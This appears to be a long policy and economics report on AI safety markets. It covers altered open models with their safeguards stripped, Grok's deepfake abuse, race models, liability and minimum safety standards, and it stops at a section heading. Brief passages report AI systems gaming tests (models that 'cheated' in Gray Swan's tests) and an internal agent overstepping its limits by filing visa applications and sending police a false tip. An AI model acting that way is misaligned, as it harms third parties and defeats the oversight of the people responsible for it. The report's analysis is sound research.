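Some of these reasons appear in complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The agency released 153 of the 873 complaints that mention Grok, and Novak (2026) published a selection in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*. A fiction writer objected that Grok had begun refusing to write about crimes and kidnappings and lectured users about morality. Another person wanted to make explicit deepfakes without restrictions, but added that they never wanted to abuse anything. If the deepfakes showed real people who hadn't consented, they would harm those people even if the user didn't mean to. Novak couldn't verify the complaints, and people who complain to a regulator aren't typical customers.

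Nobody seems to have measured how many users have each reason. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum about open models, notes that there is little empirical research on what draws people to such models or puts them off. It also mentions that outside researchers can examine and attack an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, which is a professional use unrelated to refusals.

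### What counts of altered models measure

The best figures on supply come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for open models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. An average of about 89 originals appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after that. On GitHub, the number of new applications using altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

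Supply has clearly grown, but the jump in models is weak evidence that more people want them. The jump came just after altering a model became much easier, so the same level of interest could have produced more models. The rise in applications is better evidence of demand. It began months earlier, while altered models were becoming easier to obtain and run.

The number of models can also grow much faster than the number of users. Suppose 100 altered models have 50 users each and one popular model has 100,000. If hobbyists publish another 100 small models that attract 50 new users each, the number of models almost doubles while the number of users rises by about 5%. Most of the applications probably have small audiences. The 1,643 that 10a Labs found had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each. Stars are similar to bookmarks, and many people use software without leaving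 one.

Altered models are a small share of open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 open models. The 3,471 originals would be 0.4% of those models, and the originals and copies together would be 1.4%. These percentages are rough, because the two studies cover different periods and the larger one includes models that produce images. Other counts of altered models differ, perhaps because they treat copies differently. 10a Labs cites two 2025 studies that found 8,608 and about 11,000.

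The segment could also be growing while its share of AI use shrinks. Total traffic on OpenRouter rose nearly eightfold between January and July 2026, faster than the output of altered models had risen a few months earlier. Some people who want fewer refusals also don't need an altered model, because ordinary open models already handle much of OpenRouter's role-play.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The share of users who intend harm may differ, because criminals have good reason to keep their best tools off a public website and hobbyists may publish menacing programs that nobody runs. The malicious category was also broad, covering content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards as well as tools for hacking and fraud. An AI model sorted the applications in a single pass, and the researchers didn't measure how often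 it was wrong.

General chatbots were the largest group of applications, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Some of the document programs may reflect the second reason in the table. A program that summarises court records, for example, is no use to a law firm if it stops whenever a file describes a murder.

### Grok and the sale of looser rules

Closed products can compete on looser rules too, and Grok is the most prominent example. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which draws on internal documents and interviews with former employees, describes how xAI relaxed its rules on sexual material and released sexualised companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner) in a push for more users. Safety staff at X, Musk's social media site, had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let people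 make sexual images of children.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and later disclosed some figures on Grok to investors. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) gives about 117 million monthly users, up from about 89 million three months earlier. But SpaceX's *S-1/A* counts anyone who used the service once in 30 days, and many people come across Grok simply because it is part of X. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* puts paying Grok subscribers at only 1.9 million in March. Subscription revenue from Grok and X together rose by $365 million in 2025.

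Adult content may account for much of this use. Gruber (2026) quotes a report in which two recent xAI employees estimated that well over half of Grok's traffic involved pornography, adult role-play or similar activity. According to Herald Business, people also sent such requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it cost less. Buyers who want loose rules evidently still care about price. The estimate comes from anonymous sources, though, and it measures traffic, not the number of users. If a tenth of users each send 15 times as many requests as the others, they produce more than 60% of the traffic, so most Grok users may have no interest in adult content.

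The main harm to third parties became public after xAI gave all users image-editing tools in December 2025. People used them to make sexualised images of others without consent. According to The Independent, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long criticised Musk, estimated that Grok produced more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 25,000 involving children.

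Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and xAI restricted Grok's image tools to paying customers. The company also said in January that it had blocked requests for sexualised images of real people, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found such material on the platform.

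Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general as alleging that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." Virginia also argued that restricting the tools to subscribers had only made the abuse profitable. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tools, and that its responses include notifying the police. A paywall excludes most users and makes the rest easier to trace, but it also gives the seller a financial interest in providing whatever the remaining customers want.

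Tightening the rules later is expensive for a company that attracted customers with loose ones. One person in Novak's collection had bought a discounted subscription and found within weeks that Grok blocked nearly every video request. Another said a bank had refunded their payment in full because of a "mass cancellation". A developer that was strict from the start would have fewer such customers to lose.

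### What makes the segment grow

Stricter mainstream products can push lawful users to other services. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate whether ChatGPT users were adults, and some adults complained that it had misclassified them, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*. An adult whom ChatGPT treats as a child has a reason to try another service, even if they want nothing unusual. No public study seems to have tracked whether users move to a rival after a refusal, so the number who do is unknown.

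*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that open models have been catching up with closed ones, so users who switch to models with few safeguards also give up less capability than they once did. Each better open model gives people who alter models a better starting point. Models with few safeguards can therefore improve without their suppliers spending anything on research.

Low copying costs also keep prices down, because when anyone can copy a model, a seller who adds a large markup will lose customers to one who doesn't. One commercial seller in the 10a Labs study charges $0.20 per million input tokens for a model without the usual safeguards, close to the 2025 average for open models on OpenRouter. Buyers don't seem to pay much extra to avoid safeguards, though the comparison is loose because sellers usually charge more for output than for input. The same company charges $0.50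 for a version designed for role-play, so sellers may still earn a premium by fitting a model to a particular audience.

Even if a model is cheap to copy, running it costs money. SpaceX's Grok Bot had 800,000 paying weekly users by November 2026, but *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue.

### What holds it back

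Hosted services depend on other companies to collect payments and reach people's phones. Suppose a card processor earns 3%, or $30,000, on a companion app's yearly sales of $1 million. If there is a 1% chance that the app draws the processor into a scandal costing it $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000, and the processor is better off dropping the app even if nearly all its users are law-abiding. App stores face a similar calculation, though they don't always choose the cautious option. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Apple's store rated the Grok app as suitable from age 13, even though the app offered AI companions.

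These companies have no such control over a model that someone runs at home. If they shut down a hosted service, some of its customers may move to open models on their own computers. The number of users could fall while those who remain become harder to supervise.

Lawsuits can be a stronger deterrent for large companies. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. Grok subscriptions start at $10 a month, so the penalty for one proven violation would equal almost 21 years of revenue from a basic subscriber. SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for possible legal losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That is more than the increase in subscription revenue from Grok and X in 2025, though some of the reserve may be for other disputes. SpaceX also warned investors that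 it could lose access to some markets because of official investigations, Satter and colleagues report.

Such penalties hardly affect the people who alter open models, even where the law doesn't exempt them. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 publishers of altered models, of whom 61% had released only one. Originals had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, so removing an original usually leaves copies in circulation.

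Mainstream developers can also shrink the segment by relaxing their own rules. In October 2025, OpenAI announced an adult mode for ChatGPT, which could have served lawful users while keeping the product's other safeguards. It delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that the company first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian article, reported there was still no launch date. Without an adult mode, OpenAI left much of the lawful demand to less cautious sellers.

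OpenAI had reasons beyond prudishness to hesitate. Companion and adult products can harm their users, for example by encouraging dependence. They can also make third parties less safe, because a developer that permits some sexual content has to separate it from illegal content. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line faces "more gray areas". Partial answers of the kind Zheng and colleagues tested could win back people who merely dislike refusals, with less risk.

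### How a small segment can cause much of the harm

Even among Grok's users, a small minority could have made all 3 million sexualised images. If each image came from a different person, those people would be about 3% of the 89 million who used Grok that month. The true share was probably lower, because some people must have made many images. The harm was still large because Grok made each image quick to produce and X gave it an audience.

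The low-safety segment can have an outsized effect on the whole market because it attracts a higher proportion of people who intend harm, and their attempts succeed more often. In a hypothetical market of a million users, 1% choose a model with few safeguards.

| | Mainstream models | Models with few safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| People who attempt serious harm | 990 (1 in 1,000) | 100 (1 in 100) |
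| Share who succeed | 5% | 50% |
| Successful attempts | 49.5 | 50 |

The 1% of users account for half the successful attempts. But if the models with few safeguards disappeared and all 100 of those attackers used mainstream models, five would still succeed, so successful attempts would fall by 45. If another 10,000 novelists and security professionals switched to models with few safeguards, the segment would double and cause no additional serious harm.

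Stricter safeguards can increase total harm if attackers switch models. Suppose mainstream developers tighten their safeguards and halve the success rate on their models to 2.5%. If nobody leaves, there are about 25 fewer successful attempts. But every attacker who moves to a model with few safeguards becomes 20 times as likely to succeed. Total harm rises if more than 52 of the 990 attackers move, or about one in 19.

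## How competition changes what developers spend on safety

Competition can push a developer's spending on safety up or down, depending on whether safety helps it win. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, has suggested that the safety at risk in a competition is the part that doesn't also improve performance. A coding agent that deletes its customers' files loses sales, so rivals will compete to fix that fault. But few customers leave because a model could help someone attack a stranger, so a developer in a hurry can neglect that risk.

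Dafoe describes competitive pressure as how much a little more effort raises a company's chance of winning. This pressure is greatest when rivals are level and low for a company far ahead or far behind, because extra effort would hardly change that company's chances.

Economic models of AI companies differ on how competition affects safety spending, mainly because their assumptions differ about what a company gains or loses from safety.

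### When accidents cost adapters money

Tsoy studies a market in which safety pays. One developer sells access to several competing adapters, and accidents cost the adapters money. Events happen in four stages:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each adapter bargains with the developer over the fee for access.
3. Each adapter decides how much safety training to add.
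4. The adapters decide how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

An adapter's cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where n is the amount of useful safety data behind its model and a is what a sale would cost with a perfectly trained model. The other term, b/n^β, is the extra cost of accidents. It equals b when n is 1, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it. If b is $8 and β is 0.5, accidents cost $8 per sale with one unit of data, $4 with four units and $2 with sixteen, so each halving takes four times as much data.

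Every adapter has a target for the finished product's total safety. If the target is 100 units and the developer's training provides 20, the adapter adds 80, but if the developer's training provides 50, the adapter adds only 50. More training by the developer therefore saves adapters money but doesn't make the finished product safer until that training alone exceeds their target.

Competition among adapters raises that target above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. An adapter with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Suppose five adapters sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). For every $100 that one of them gains by reducing accidents, the other four lose about $57 between them, so the industry gains only about $43. The adapter cares about the full $100, so with β at 0.5 it aims for about 76% more safety data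 than would maximise industry profit.

This extra spending isn't necessarily wasteful, because lower costs also benefit customers. When Tsoy's formulas include that benefit, the same five adapters spend slightly too little. If their products were much more alike, at 0.8 on the scale, they would aim for about 12% too much. Neither calculation includes the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the right level of safety is higher than these figures suggest.

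Adding more adapters lowers each one's target, because each earns less and so has less to gain from reducing accidents. In the same example, going from two adapters to five lowers the target by about 22%, and going to ten lowers it by about 42%. The developer's incentive to do safety training grows, because one round of training serves every adapter. With enough adapters, the developer does all the safety training itself.

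The developer may still do too little because it pays for the training before it negotiates fees. Suppose extra training would cost $60 and be worth $20 to each of five adapters, or $100 in total. If the developer can negotiate fees equal to only half of that gain, it collects $50 and loses $10, so it doesn't do the training. The adapters would be better off if they jointly paid for it, but each one negotiates alone. Tsoy finds that the developer invests more if it charges flat subscriptions instead of charging per token, because per-token charges raise the cost of every sale and lead adapters to sell less.

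These results depend on accidents hurting the companies that deploy AI. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risk. The main version has only one developer, so it shows how competition among adapters, but not among developers, affects safety.

### Newcomers with less reputation to lose

If safety training makes a model less useful, a company with looser standards has an advantage. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) studied a newcomer trying to match the performance of an established company that has more data. Each company chooses how many of its training examples teach the most useful answer and how many teach the safest one. Each company also has a limit on how unsafe its model can be before its reputation suffers, and the newcomer's limit is looser.

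Jagadeesan and colleagues justify this difference by noting that some rules apply only to companies that train very large models, and that the public notices more faults in popular products. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations will appear 1,000 times a month in a product with a billion monthly conversations, but only about once every ten months in a product with 100,000.

Safety training limits the established company's performance, however much data it has. A newcomer with a looser limit can therefore catch up with a finite amount of data, even if the established company has an infinite amount. The newcomer's advantage grows as the established company collects more data. Using a measured rate at which language models improve with data, Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate that, over a middle range, if the established company increases its data 16-fold, the newcomer has to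 increase its own only about 8-fold to keep up. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs hardly any more.

The advantage shrinks quickly if the newcomer has to be nearly as safe as the incumbent. Each company's safety limit lowers the best performance it could reach with unlimited data. When the gap between the two companies' best performance is halved, the newcomer needs about eight times as much data, or about fifteen times as much once the gap is small.

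This makes entry easier for companies that spend less on safety. If an established model scores 8 for safety and a newcomer's model scores 4, the average across users falls from 8 to 7 when the newcomer attracts a quarter of them, even if the established model doesn't change. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that stricter scrutiny of dominant companies could encourage competition but also lead to a race to the bottom on safety.

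The prediction depends on users choosing by performance alone. They might plausibly ignore safeguards that protect strangers, but a newcomer with poor privacy would lose some customers. Larger developers also don't always make safer models, since models from Google and SpaceX were among those that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests.

### Racing for a first prize

A developer may also neglect safety because it fears a rival will finish first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety,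 and the risk of catastrophe rises.

A simple hypothetical race shows why. Firms with equal budgets divide their money between speed and safety and compete for one prize. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe that destroys the prize equals the fraction of its budget that the winner spent on speed. With N firms, each does best by spending (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of its budget on speed. That fraction, which is also the chance of catastrophe, is 33% with two firms, 40% with three, 44% with five and 47% with ten. Every firm would prefer a slower race, but a firm that slows down alone is more likely to lose.

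Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if enough firms are competing, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that increasing the harm a catastrophe would cause doesn't slow the race at all. Suppose two firms face a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $100 billion, whichever launches first. The first to launch also wins a prize worth $20 billion. A firm that launches first can expect to gain $10 billion, and one that launches second can expect to lose $10 billion, so launching first leaves a firm $20 billion better off. If the catastrophe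 would cost each firm $500 billion, both results are $40 billion worse, but launching first still leaves a firm $20 billion better off.

The shared risk cancels out only because it is the same whichever firm launches. If a firm's own care reduces the risk, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, a worse potential catastrophe gives the firm some reason to be careful.

All race models assume a large reward for being first, and the evidence for one is mixed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that leading developers have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on that investment. But leads in today's market don't last long. On OpenRouter, a model typically loses about a quarter of its revenue share within four weeks of a comparable rival's release.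 The race models are more realistic if a future system could speed up its developer's research so much that nobody else could catch up.

### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

Developers with more computing power can do more safety work, but they can also build more dangerous models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the term *safety tax* for the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. They describe performance (p) and safety (s) with two formulas:

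p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α / p^δ

A and B are constants, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and δ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. When developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if δ is greater than α/β and raises it if δ is smaller.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a fall in prices lets a developer use four times as much computing power for both performance and safety. Performance doubles, and the additional safety work would double the odds of avoiding disaster if performance stayed the same.

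| | Before the price fall | After, if δ = 0.5 | After, if δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Odds of avoiding disaster | 9 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Risk of disaster | 10% | 7% | 18% |

Jensen and colleagues noted that researchers knew much less about how safety improves with computing power than about how performance does. The formulas therefore show what to measure, but not whether cheaper computing has made AI safer.

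Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that extra resources can help or hurt, but in their model the result depends on the number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of the money on safety, but it increases the risk when there are many.

Helping only one developer can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one company makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy may only bring two companies level and intensify the race. Even subsidising a company that is somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe. This fits Dafoe's point that pressure is greatest between close competitors.

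### Whether one developer's caution slows the others

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit from a credible promise to be careful, because its rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too. In the invented race with two firms, if one commits to spending 25% of its budget on speed instead of 33%, the other does best by cutting its share to 31%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 33% to 28%. The careful firm wins less often, but its prize is more likely to survive, so its expected winnings rise from 33.3% to 33.5% of the prize, while its rival's rise from 33.3% to 38.2%.

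When one developer slows down, its rivals may speed up if the market has more than two developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the prize for leading the market with the value each developer keeps whether or not it leads. If one of N evenly matched developers slows down a little, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that value. This condition always holds with two developers. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with five, more than 15 times.

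Gan also analyzes a case in which three developers choose how much computing power to devote to making their models more capable. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three race, a figure taken from a forecasting group's scenario.

| | Share of computing power that rivals use for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One almost stops | 35% | 57% |
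| A common rule makes all three almost stop | 0.06% | 6% |

One developer's restraint reduces risk 27% as much as a common rule for all developers would. The benefit of a common rule depends heavily on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing carries a 25% risk, the rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points under a higher assumed risk.

Extra safety spending also reduces risk less than it would if developers didn't respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety budget rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing becomes less dangerous, so developers increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%. If a common rule also limited speed, the chance would be about 4%.

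On September 29, 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) joined a White House accord on superintelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that the accord's audits could reduce risk but wouldn't slow the race.

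Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to keep a promise that competitors haven't made. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in the new version of February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead begins with recommendations for the whole industry.

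PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's argument that, if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Gan's scenario only partly supports this. In it, one developer's pause still reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, but all the developers are equally careful. If the most careful developer pauses, the world may depend more on companies that take greater risks, and safety research may suffer. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it influenced the decision to drop the promise.

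The change also makes future promises less credible. Rivals have a reason to slow down only if they expect a careful developer to keep its word when doing so becomes expensive, and a company that can rewrite its own policy gives them little assurance that it will.

An agreement among all the leading developers would avoid some of these problems. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for such limits on November 23, 2026, with perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens.

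A week later, OpenAI made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI could become relative to people, and would have to show adequate safeguards before each further step.

Perplexity would be an imperfect basis for such limits because developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity could therefore change how developers race without slowing them much.

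Companies may support shared limits out of self-interest as well as concern for the public. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that shared rules can relieve the pressure on firms to sacrifice safety. But Gan points out that each company would still gain by secretly breaking such an agreement, so someone would have to check compliance. Competition authorities might also object if rivals used safety meetings to agree on prices or output.

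Sharing discoveries could also reduce the incentive to race. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Releasing an open model months after building it doesn't have this effect, because the developer keeps its lead in the meantime. It can also give more people access to a model without safeguards.

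### Making harm to strangers a cost

Lawsuits can give a developer a reason to protect people who aren't its customers. In the earlier example, a safeguard that would spare strangers $5 of expected harm loses the developer $1 per customer. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it gains $4 per customer by installing the safeguard. The safeguard is worth installing if the developer expects to pay for more than 20% of the harm.

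Under ordinary negligence law, victims usually have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult with a new technology, because courts may not know what a careful developer would have done. Strict liability makes a company responsible for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the law on dangerous animals, which in many places makes a tiger's owner responsible for anyone it hurts. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones a court would not have thought to require.

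If fines doubled what each accident costs an adapter, Tsoy's cost formula with β at 0.5 implies that adapters that do their own safety training would aim for about 59% more safety data. Accidents per sale would fall by about 21%. Tsoy finds similar results when the developer is liable instead, since the two sides still negotiate over the gains from safety. But higher fines reduce the profit from using AI, so some firms may not adopt it.

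Liability could also change the race between two firms that each face a 10% chance of losing $100 billion. If the first to launch must compensate the other for its losses, launching first and waiting both have an expected value of zero. If it must also compensate anyone else, waiting becomes the better choice.

Victims can sue only if they know who harmed them. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither incident did much damage, but Anthropic told the governments involved only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in its logs. The White House then ordered leading developers to disclose such incidents immediately and help repair any damage. A disclosure rule like this makes liability more effective, because developers don't have to pay for harm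 that nobody can trace to them.

A company also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most $200 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the expected benefit to society would be twice the cost. Requiring insurance could help with a disaster of this size, but no insurer could pay for one that ended civilisation.

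Kahn also warns that strict liability could discourage open models and lead AI companies to take over their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for an adapter's mistakes may prefer to sell the finished product itself, so that it can control how people use the model. It lacks that control over an open model, and it may earn too little from giving one away to cover the claims. Altered versions often come from individuals who can't pay much in damages. Strict liability could therefore stop a careful developer from releasing new open models while doing little to deter people who remove safeguards from existing ones.

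## How a safety floor works when every seller is covered

A safety floor sets in advance how safe a developer's model has to be, whereas liability makes the developer pay after the model has caused harm. Even if every seller obeys the floor, it improves the worst product and also changes what all the sellers charge and how safe they choose to make their products.

### Why the safer seller moves too

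Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied a floor in a market where quality is a fixed cost and sellers choose quality before price. Suppose the floor lies between the safety levels of two sellers. It then works in four steps:

1. The low-safety seller moves up to the floor.
2. The two products are now more alike, so buyers switch more readily for a lower price and the sellers compete harder on price.
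3. The high-safety seller, which already met the floor, raises its own safety to regain some distance from its rival.
4. It regains only part of that distance, because each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. The price per unit of safety falls for both products.

Ronnen concludes that every buyer gains, more people buy, and everyone who buys gets higher quality than before. The earlier two-seller model, with safety levels of 0.2533 and 0.0482, shows how large these effects are. The last column shows what happens if the floor is too high for the second seller.

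| | No floor | Floor of 0.06 | Floor of 0.096 | One seller left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the safer product | 0.2533 | 0.2552 | 0.2640 | 0.25 |
| Safety of the other product | 0.0482 | 0.06 | 0.096 | none |
| Price of the safer product | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.092 | 0.125 |
| Price of the other product | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.017 | none |
| People who buy nothing | 21.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 50% |
| Average safety of products sold | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.208 | 0.25 |
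| Average over everyone, counting non-buyers as zero | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.172 | 0.125 |
| Buyers' net benefit | 0.0432 | 0.0466 | 0.0581 | 0.03125 |
| Sellers' profit | 0.0260 | 0.0240 | 0.0160 | 0.03125 |
| Buyers and sellers combined | 0.0692 | 0.0706 | 0.0741 | 0.0625 |

With a floor of 0.06, the safer product improves slightly and becomes cheaper. For a buyer with a taste for safety of 0.8, net benefit rises from 0.095 to 0.100. A buyer with a taste of 0.3, who buys the less safe product, pays more for it, but their net benefit still rises from 0.0042 to 0.0058.

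These gains come out of the sellers' profits, which fall by about 8% for the high-safety seller and about 6% for its rival. In theory, the low-safety seller benefits from a floor just above the safety level it would have chosen anyway. The high-safety seller knows that its rival can't go below the floor, so it moves further away by raising its own safety. With these costs, however, the low-safety seller's gain is tiny and disappears once the floor is about 1% above the level it would have chosen, so neither seller has much reason to ask for a floor.

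### When a seller leaves

If the floor rises past about 0.096, the low-safety seller can no longer cover its costs and leaves the market. The remaining seller serves half the public with a product whose safety level is 0.25. The average safety of products sold therefore rises to 0.25, the highest in its row, while the average over everyone falls to 0.125, the lowest in its row. A regulator who tested only the products on sale would think the stricter floor had worked best.

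According to Chen and Serfes (2012), in *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*, this is the only way a floor does harm in Ronnen's model. The harm may be hard to notice, because if developers decide whether to enter after the government announces the floor, the second one never enters and there is no closure to count.

The safer seller can also drive its rival out of the market. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) describes an earlier result by Stefan Lutz, in which the safer seller slightly lowers its quality when the floor leaves its rival with almost no profit. With a floor of 0.09, both sellers could survive. But if the safer seller commits to a safety level of 0.21 before its rival chooses, the rival would lose money at the floor and more above it. The safer seller then has the market to itself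 and earns about 0.030 instead of 0.017. Average safety over everyone falls to 0.105, well below its level without a floor.

This strategy works only if there is a floor, because otherwise the rival could drop to a lower safety level and stay in business. The floor also has to be high. With a floor of 0.06, the leader would have to cut its own safety so far that it would earn less than by sharing the market.

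The seller that leaves is sometimes the safer one. Lutz (2005), in *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation*, considers a leader whose costs of quality are 50% higher than its rival's. In the units used here, the leader starts at a quality of 0.171 and the rival at 0.043. A floor of 0.0855 is half the leader's level but above the rival's. The rival can no longer make money at the bottom of the market, so it moves up to 0.25. The leader can't compete profitably against that with either higher or lower quality, and it closes.

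Average safety over everyone then rises from 0.102 to 0.125, even though only half the public still buys. Losing a competitor harms average safety less when the surviving developer can produce safety more cheaply. Lutz warns that the result is sensitive to the exact floor and the size of the cost difference. A regulator would have to know both to predict which developer would survive.

### When safety costs more for each customer

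In Ronnen's model, sellers pay for quality once. Crampes and Hollander (1995) instead studied sellers whose cost per unit rises with quality, as it does when a developer screens every request with a second model. *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (Ecchia and Lambertini, 1995) reports Crampes and Hollander's main results: a floor still raises combined welfare and the low-quality seller's profit, but buyers of the better product gain only if the quality gap between the products shrinks enough.

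Ecchia and Lambertini calculate the safety floor that is best for buyers and sellers combined when everyone must buy one of two products. Suppose tastes for safety run from 2 to 3 and supplying safety s costs s² per customer. Without a floor, the sellers choose safety levels of 1.63 and 0.88 and split the market equally. The best floor is 1.20, which forces the less safe seller to improve, and the safer seller responds by raising its safety to 1.73. Average safety rises from 1.25 to 1.39. The less safe seller now has 64% of customers and earns 18% more, even though the floor constrains only that seller directly, while the safer seller's profit falls by 64%.

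A floor looks less attractive if people can decline to buy. Kuhn also considers minimum standards in a market where buyers value the product for reasons other than its quality. In the earlier example, an AI model is worth $9 a month to buyers apart from its safety, and their tastes for safety run from zero to $20. Suppose the government raises the minimum from one unit of safety to 1.5.

| Per 100 people | No floor | Floor of 1.5 units |
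|---|---|---|
| Buyers of the safer model (2 units) | 35 | 38 |
| Buyers of the less safe model | 40 | 34 |
| People who buy nothing | 25 | 28 |
| Price of the safer model | $27.00 | $23.77 |
| Price of the less safe model | $14.00 | $17.54 |
| Average safety of products sold | 1.47 | 1.76 |
| Buyers' net benefit | $685 | $839 |
| Sellers' profit | $405 | $228 |
| Buyers and sellers combined | $1,090 | $1,067 |

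Buyers as a group gain, but those who care least about safety lose. Someone with a taste of $6 gained $1.00 from the basic model and now gains only $0.46. About three people in 100 stop buying, although no seller has left. Buyers and sellers together lose $23, because the floor makes some people pay for safety that costs more to supply than it is worth to them.

### Competition in quantities and more than two sellers

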